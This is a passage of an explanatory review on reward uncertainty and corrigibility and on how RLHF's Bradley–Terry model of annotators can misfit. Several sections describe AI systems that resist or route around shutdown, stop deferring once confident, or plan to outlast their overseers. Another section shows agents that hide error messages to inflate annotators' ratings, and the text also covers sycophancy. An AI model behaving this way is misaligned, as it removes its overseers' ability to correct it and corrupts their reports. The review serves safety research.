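Suppose Alice trains a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't score it sensibly. A robot that takes the function literally may drive through lava. With inverse reward design, the robot instead infers that any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, because the training environment had no lava, so it treats lava as possibly very bad.

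The robot also has to use this uncertainty when it plans. If it maximises expected reward, it acts as if it were certain of the average reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample plausible reward functions and choose the path with the best worst-case reward. In simulations, this kept robots away from lava much more often than following the written reward did. The method worked even when the robot had no lava detector and relied on 50 raw measurements of the ground. The task was harder when the designer based the reward on a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

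The robot can define the worst case by picking one worst reward function for the whole path or a new one at every step. The stepwise version was much more reliable because it needs only one sampled function that makes lava bad. The whole-path version needs a single function that captures the worst case for every kind of terrain.

Worst-case planning also requires a reference point. If the app measures everything relative to A, the worst case is 0 for leaving the person with A, −0.85 for committing to B and −0.10 for asking, so it chooses A. If it measures everything relative to B, the worst case is −1.39 for A, 0 for B and −0.10 for asking, so it chooses B, even though nothing about the person has changed. In the robot simulations, measuring rewards relative to typical behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test environments were so similar.

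The app could avoid this problem by comparing each option with the better of A and B under each possible gap. The largest possible loss is then 1.39 for leaving A, 0.85 for committing and 0.10 for asking, so the app asks regardless of which reference point the designer picks.

No version of worst-case planning helps if the true reward is far from every function in the sample. Adding every possible reward function doesn't solve this, because every policy then has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest possible regret, by a bound that Armstrong and Mindermann apply.

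### When a wrong model removes the reason to defer

In the off-switch game, the robot lets the person stop it because, according to its model, the person's decision is informative. If the model is wrong, that reason can disappear. An AI system is called corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, a definition that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes from Soares and colleagues.

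Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can make a value learner incorrigible in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer gets the sign wrong, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

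The faulty robot expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. In 5 percent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the action loses 50. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, enough to make it negative whatever the person does.

Giving the person a shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The robot treats the order to shut down as evidence about θ, but its faulty reward function assigns a higher reward to continuing for both values of θ, so no order could change its decision.

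Something similar can happen to the savings app without any programming error. After 10,000 choices by the impatient person, the app's fitted gap is 0.20. If the person then refuses B, the app treats the refusal as one more noisy choice, which has a 45 percent probability under its model. The fitted gap falls by about 0.0002. If the app acts on its estimate, the person would have to refuse B 1,000 times in a row before the gap reached zero.

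Checking the model may not reveal the fault. Carey describes a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, so it passes the trial period that Milli and colleagues propose, and then keeps taking the bad action. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore shutdown orders.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a confident robot may refuse to defer even when its reward function has no error. For example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and the benefit to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Letting Alice decide is worth 40.5 on average if her answer is always right, but each percentage point of misleading answers lowers this by 0.41. If more than about 1.2 percent of answers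 are misleading, booking without asking is better on average.

Neth distinguishes deferring from learning. If 2 percent of Alice's answers are misleading, the assistant loses nothing by hearing her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Booking it regardless may be sensible if the assistant's prior is good. But the off-switch game was supposed to make robots safe without requiring designers to specify human preferences correctly, and Neth argues that specifying the right prior is probably just as hard.

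Robust decision rules don't necessarily solve this problem. Neth notes that agents giving extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes refuse free information because it could be misleading. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds in its model that when people are not fully rational, a robot needs some uncertainty about their preferences to keep its off switch, but uncertainty alone isn't enough.

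### Fully updated deference

A learner that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this argument about very capable AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response to Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

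In an example on Arbital, an AI system considers three possible goals. It starts to pursue the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that one of the other two goals must be right, but doesn't know which. If a compromise between those two would be worth 5, and the programmers, who know the right goal, could achieve 8 without the system, the system should let them shut it down.

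But the system may also be able to avoid shutdown, study the programmers until it knows the right goal, and then pursue that goal itself. If it is more capable than they are, it might expect to achieve 10. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from people, but not necessarily to let them stay in control. A system that foresees this could resist shutdown from the start.

Making the uncertainty permanent doesn't solve the problem. Some uncertainty can remain even if people are perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when a person's action is best under both of two possible goals, a learner that sees it may never become certain which goal is the true one. But according to Arbital, a system that can learn nothing more will maximise the average of the remaining goals. It then behaves like a system with a single fixed goal and has no reason to defer.

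Defenders of reward uncertainty can reply that a system with a good prior and a good human model would end up pursuing what people want, so its refusal to defer would do no harm. Arbital accepts this but says nobody knows how to specify such a prior. Both sides can agree that uncertainty helps while a learner is still learning. They disagree about whether designers can get the underlying model close enough to right, which an alarm gives reason to doubt.

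### Deference fixed outside the model

A more direct reply is to build in obedience separately from the learned reward. Suppose the programmers in Carey's game force the robot to obey shutdown orders. The person first orders the safe action. A working robot obeys, which gives a value of 1. A faulty robot disobeys, so the person shuts it down, which gives a value of 0. The average value of the game is now 0.9.

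The savings app could have a similar rule. Code outside the learner would cancel any commitment the person refuses, whatever the fitted gap. After an alarm, the same code would require the app to ask before committing to B, so one refusal would be enough to stop it, instead of 1,000.

This works less well if the learner can plan around the rule. When Carey gives the faulty robot a route that avoids the place where the button works, it takes that route. The designer could reward the robot for shutting down, but then even a working robot would shut itself down. The designer could instead make the robot indifferent by giving it exactly as much reward for shutting down as it expects from continuing. In Carey's simple version, the robot still avoids the button if doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

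*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another approach, in which a system acts as if it will never be shut down, so it has no reason to prepare for shutdown or resist it. Some common learning algorithms already behave this way, because they calculate an action's value as if they will always be able to act optimally afterwards.

Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and whose code is simple enough for them to verify. The system should have no incentive to damage or avoid this module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's reward function, prior or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not present one.

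### The costs of too much caution

Caution has drawbacks even when it works as intended. If the fitted gap of 0.20 is right, asking every time halves the app's benefit to the person. If the gap is −0.85 or 1.39, always leaving them with A yields 0.27 less per decision than committing and 0.59 less than asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, and they suggest using the robot's uncertainty to choose questions for the designer.

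Obedience also has a drawback, because a robot that follows every order can never do better than the person giving them. Milli and colleagues found that the less rational the person is, the more a robot with the right model can eventually gain by sometimes disobeying, although the robot also takes longer to learn what that person wants.

Making actions reversible can reduce these losses. Suppose the app chooses B for the person but lets them switch back later, with a loss of 0.2 if they do. If they switch back exactly when the gap is −0.85, this trial is worth ½ × 1.39 − ½ × 0.2, or 0.59, the same as asking. If the fitted gap of 0.20 is right, the trial is worth 0.20, while asking is worth 0.10. However, the trial protects the person only if they notice the mistake and the app lets them undo it regardless of what its model predicts.

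## Checking the human model in language-model preference training

The Bradley–Terry model is most widely used to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read a prompt and two answers and pick the better one, and a learner infers from many such choices what makes an answer good. An error in the model of how annotators choose can affect everyone who uses the finished system.

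### From comparisons to a trained model

Each comparison consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a number, gives each answer a score r(x, y). Developers adjust it to minimise

Σ ln(1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])),

which is the Bradley–Terry model's log loss with β fixed at 1. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour. If π₀(y) is the original probability of an answer, the ideal result is

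π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(τ·r(x, y)),

where τ sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. Solving the last formula for the reward gives ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]/τ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels, and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

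*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that this loss leads to the best-fitting wrong value when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Which value fits best depends on how often each comparison appears in the data, as it did with the impatient person's pooled choices.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the human model fits exactly if the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt come independently from separate sources. A developer could arrange this by taking every preferred answer from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak one. Despite the exact fit, the reward would measure only how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given answer.

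The reward also depends on the prompt, which makes the human model harder to contradict. A flexible reward model can fit each prompt separately, just as a learner with a separate gap for each menu fits the impatient person. A chatbot trained on that person's judgements would then recommend A whenever A is available today.

Many datasets contain only one pair of answers per prompt. The test by Singh and Davidov needs a closed loop of comparisons, so it cannot find a misfit within any of these prompts. A developer can still check how well the reward model predicts choices on new prompts, but poor predictions could come from too little data as well as from a wrong human model.

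### How far annotators agree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets. They counted preferences as diverging when annotators picked different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In the table, a kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The last two rows come from samples of diverging pairs, where the disagreement could have several causes.

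| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Agreement (weighted kappa) | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Disagreement involved length | 38% | 44% |
| Disagreement involved errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreements reflected taste or an unclear request rather than carelessness. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this, and when a group is evenly divided between two responses, its best fit gives both the same score.

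The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested did not reliably learn even that zero gap. The difference between their scores for two answers was about as large when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual label. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, which made the divisive pairs easier to identify.

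Annotators can also contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data. The majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some verdicts would have changed even if annotators had been removed at random, because smaller panels give noisier majorities.

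Repeating questions does not reveal when annotators interpret them differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently even though, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, they are judging different things. The developer then needs to fix the question rather than personalise the reward.

Some preference labels are inferred without anyone comparing two answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million preferences, drawn largely from a dataset of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts. In that dataset, a comment counts as preferred by readers over another if it was posted later but has a higher score. A reader who never saw the other comment did not reject it, so these labels can contain the wrong-menu error.

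Other labels come from language models. In *TaP* (2025), agreement among human annotators approached 80 percent on a sample of 300 prompts, while agreement among language models exceeded 90 percent. High agreement makes labels easier to fit, but language models may agree because they share a bias.

### Cycles and mixed populations

Annotators who each rank answers consistently can still produce a cycle when a developer pools their preferences. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) reports a simulation in which about 6 percent of random mixtures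 of the six possible rankings produced a cycle.

Pairwise data can also fail to reveal that annotators are divided. If half of them rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone answered at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a proof that identifying such groups requires rankings of at least three answers. In this example, those rankings would show that both groups always put B in the middle.

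*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check a dataset for a usable signal before training. Ten professional designers compared images from four generators on criteria such as typography and colour. For each criterion, the researchers measured how similar the designers' rankings were, how large the majorities were and how often pooled preferences formed cycles, then compared the results with what random raters would produce. Every criterion differed from random on at least two of the three measures, but typography and spatial accuracy carried roughly twice as much signal as colour harmony, a difference that a single overall label would have hidden.

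Cycles also appear in the choices of individual language models, where they cannot result from pooling different people's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant intransitivity in every combination of model and dataset it tested, even after controlling for the order and labels of the options. Developers who use a language model as the annotator therefore need to test its choices too.

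### Biases that fit perfectly

Unlike cycles, which the right data can reveal, a steady bias towards some property of an answer may be impossible to detect from comparisons. Suppose annotators' log odds of choosing an answer equal its advantage in quality plus 0.3 for every extra hundred words. A reward equal to quality plus 0.3 per hundred words fits their choices exactly, so no lack-of-fit test on the comparisons will detect the bias. That reward ranks an answer that is 300 words longer above one whose quality is 0.8 higher.

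Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when the belief is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures annotators' bias toward agreement by pairing answers that agree with a false belief with answers that correct it, then averaging the log odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers, so the reward contains the whole bias. When this difference is positive, a small amount of training on the reward makes the language model more sycophantic.

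To see how often real reward models have this fault, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts that challenged a correct answer or suggested a wrong one. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then had another language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers per prompt grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

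The reward models in this test were public and small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The researchers also used different instructions to produce the two groups of answers, so the reward models may have been responding partly to style.

### A fit that reverses the preference

When annotators don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted reward can favour one kind of answer while their average log odds favour another. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers to a prompt that contains a false belief. Answers a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the belief. The language model writes a, b, c and d with probabilities of 10, 50, 30 and 10 percent, and annotators compare pairs in proportion to these probabilities. The table covers only the comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer.

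| Comparison | Share of these comparisons | Agreeing answer wins | Log odds | Fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against c | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 | 40% |
| a against d | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 | 50% |
| b against c | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 | 47% |
| b against d | 20.8% | 98.0% | 3.89 | 58% |
| Weighted average | | 48.4% | 0.32 | 48.4% |

The average log odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.066. The average is positive only because of b's 98 percent win rate against d, which adds 0.81, while the other three comparisons together subtract 0.49.

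The Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce that win rate because the preferences form a cycle. Annotators choose b over d 98 percent of the time, d over c 94 percent of the time, and c over b 64 percent of the time. No single scale can put d below b and above c while also putting c above b. In the best fit, b beats d only 58 percent of the time.

At the minimum of the loss, the fitted model predicts the same total number of wins for each answer as the answer actually had. Agreeing answers win 48.4 percent of their comparisons with correcting answers, so they get a slightly lower average reward.

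It is unclear which average better describes what these annotators want. The reversal favours honesty here, but if a and b were the correcting answers, the same numbers would produce a reward for sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive average guarantees a reward for agreement if it is large enough compared with the model's prediction errors, but the errors in this example are far too large for the guarantee to apply.

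A developer could detect this fault by having annotators compare b, c and d with each other. If annotators compared only one pair per prompt, the developer would never see the cycle.

### Annotators who see only part of the work

Annotators may not see everything a language model did, especially when it runs commands and edits files as an agent, but standard RLHF assumes they do. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies annotators who see only some of what happened, form a belief about the rest and choose according to the expected reward under that belief.

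In one example, an agent that can suppress error messages installs software, and an annotator reads the log. Suppose an install succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6, and skipping the install 0. When the log is silent, the annotator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 percent chance that it skipped the install. The annotator therefore values a silent log at −0.6.

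| What the agent does | Real value | Value to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skip the install | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF would teach this agent to hide its errors even if the annotator thought a failure was 80 percent likely when the log showed no error, because a visible error would still look slightly worse.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which an agent does worse at its actual task to look good, for example by filling the log with details nobody wants to prove that an install worked. They prove that if a given outcome always looks the same to the annotator and RLHF selects a suboptimal policy, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The result also applies to DPO.

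The Bradley–Terry model fits these annotators perfectly, because their choices depend on a fixed score for how good each outcome looks to them. The learner's mistake is in what it assumes they know. In four simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner given the annotators' true beliefs found it in three, once by luck. In the fourth, a successful install looked the same to the annotator whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the learner could not tell from the comparisons how much the annotator disliked the suppression.

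In practice, a developer would have to estimate annotators' beliefs. Small errors in that estimate cause only small errors in the inferred reward if the comparisons contain enough information to determine the reward. It may be easier to show some annotators the full record and see whether their choices change.

### Setting β for each comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to judge how likely it is that each choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

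β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(t − D))),

where D is the judged probability of bias, t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The judge looks at the answer the annotator chose, so someone who avoids a trap still counts fully.

The main test used about 29,000 questions designed to elicit biases such as anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first information they see. The researchers simulated annotators who chose the biased answer at different rates, then measured how often the trained language model gave the unbiased one.

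| Biased labels for each unbiased label | β fixed at 1 | β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model scored 42.4 percent. Other fixed values of β did no better than 1, as expected, because a fixed β only rescales the reward.

Varying β can correct for biased choices even when they outnumber unbiased ones. Suppose annotators make three biased choices for every unbiased one between the same two answers. The learner will prefer the unbiased answer only if the β of the biased choices is less than a third of the β of the unbiased one. With five biased choices, it must be less than a fifth.

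The judge therefore overrules the majority, and the result depends on its accuracy. The trained model scored more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β on the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, but at most 1 point higher on the four where the judge's accuracy was below 55 percent. The judge also needed a few labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where it had the direction backwards.

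This is good evidence that the method can remove a known bias when a judge recognises it, but weaker evidence about real annotators, who did not take part, and about questions with no agreed right answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that having a language model reinterpret people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

### Preference models and ensembles

A developer who finds cycles can drop the single reward scale and have the learner predict the winner of each pair directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested two such models on artificial data in which one answer beat three others and those three formed a cycle. Both first learned the dominant answer, which is enough for 75 percent accuracy, and then started to learn the cycle. The paper's own model reached higher accuracy, while a two-dimensional version of an existing model failed to capture the cycle.

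A developer with no reward to maximise can instead aim for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the three equal groups with rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. This handles cycles but does not correct length bias, sycophancy or hidden errors, because the equilibrium is computed from the same biased preferences.

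An ensemble consists of several reward models, trained for example from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. If their scores for an answer differ, the developer can treat the score as uncertain or use the lowest one. This helps with errors that vary between members, such as those from limited data, but not with errors that all members share. In the four-answer example, every member trained on enough comparisons would give correction the same 0.066 advantage, so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty would be almost zero.

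Using different kinds of reward models may not help much either. Shapira and colleagues found that reward favoured sycophancy on a similar share of prompts across three reward models with different designs and sizes. To expose a shared error, a developer needs different evidence, such as labels from annotators who saw the full record.

### What developers report

Some developers describe checks on their preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of open reward models, notes that human preferences are often intransitive and treats the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation. Its data pipeline looks for cycles and near ties, and corrects or down-weights labels that both create cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. In the report's analysis of agreement with people, this pipeline scored 93 percent on objective tasks and 84 percent on subjective ones, compared with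 81 and 76 percent for human annotation alone.

Such cleaning can remove real mistakes, but it also removes evidence against the human model. The original public release of HelpSteer2 similarly left out pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. A Bradley–Terry model will fit the remaining data better whether or not the deleted labels were wrong, so developers should test the fit before cleaning the data.

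Developers have also reported problems after release. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI linked a model's worse behaviour to giving short-term preference signals too much weight. Such accounts show that the problem can reach users, but they don't measure how well the human model fits.

These studies use public datasets and open reward models, so they do not show how well the Bradley–Terry model fits the private data behind the largest commercial systems. Outsiders cannot test that fit without the individual labels.

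### A checklist for a preference dataset

1. Keep every individual label, including ties, with an anonymous annotator code, the time, the wording of the question and the order of the answers.
2. For some prompts, have the same annotator compare every pair among three or more answers, to expose cycles and divided populations.
3. Repeat some comparisons in a later session, with the answers in a different order and the question in different words.
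4. Ask some annotators what they took words such as "helpful" to mean.
5. Include pairs in which the better answer is known but is shorter or contradicts the user.
6. Show some annotators the full record of what the language model did, and compare their choices with those of annotators who saw only the usual part.
7. Test the fit before removing any disagreements, and report the results separately for each topic and type of request.
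8. After training, compare the reward model's average scores for agreeing and correcting answers, and for long and short answers of equal quality.
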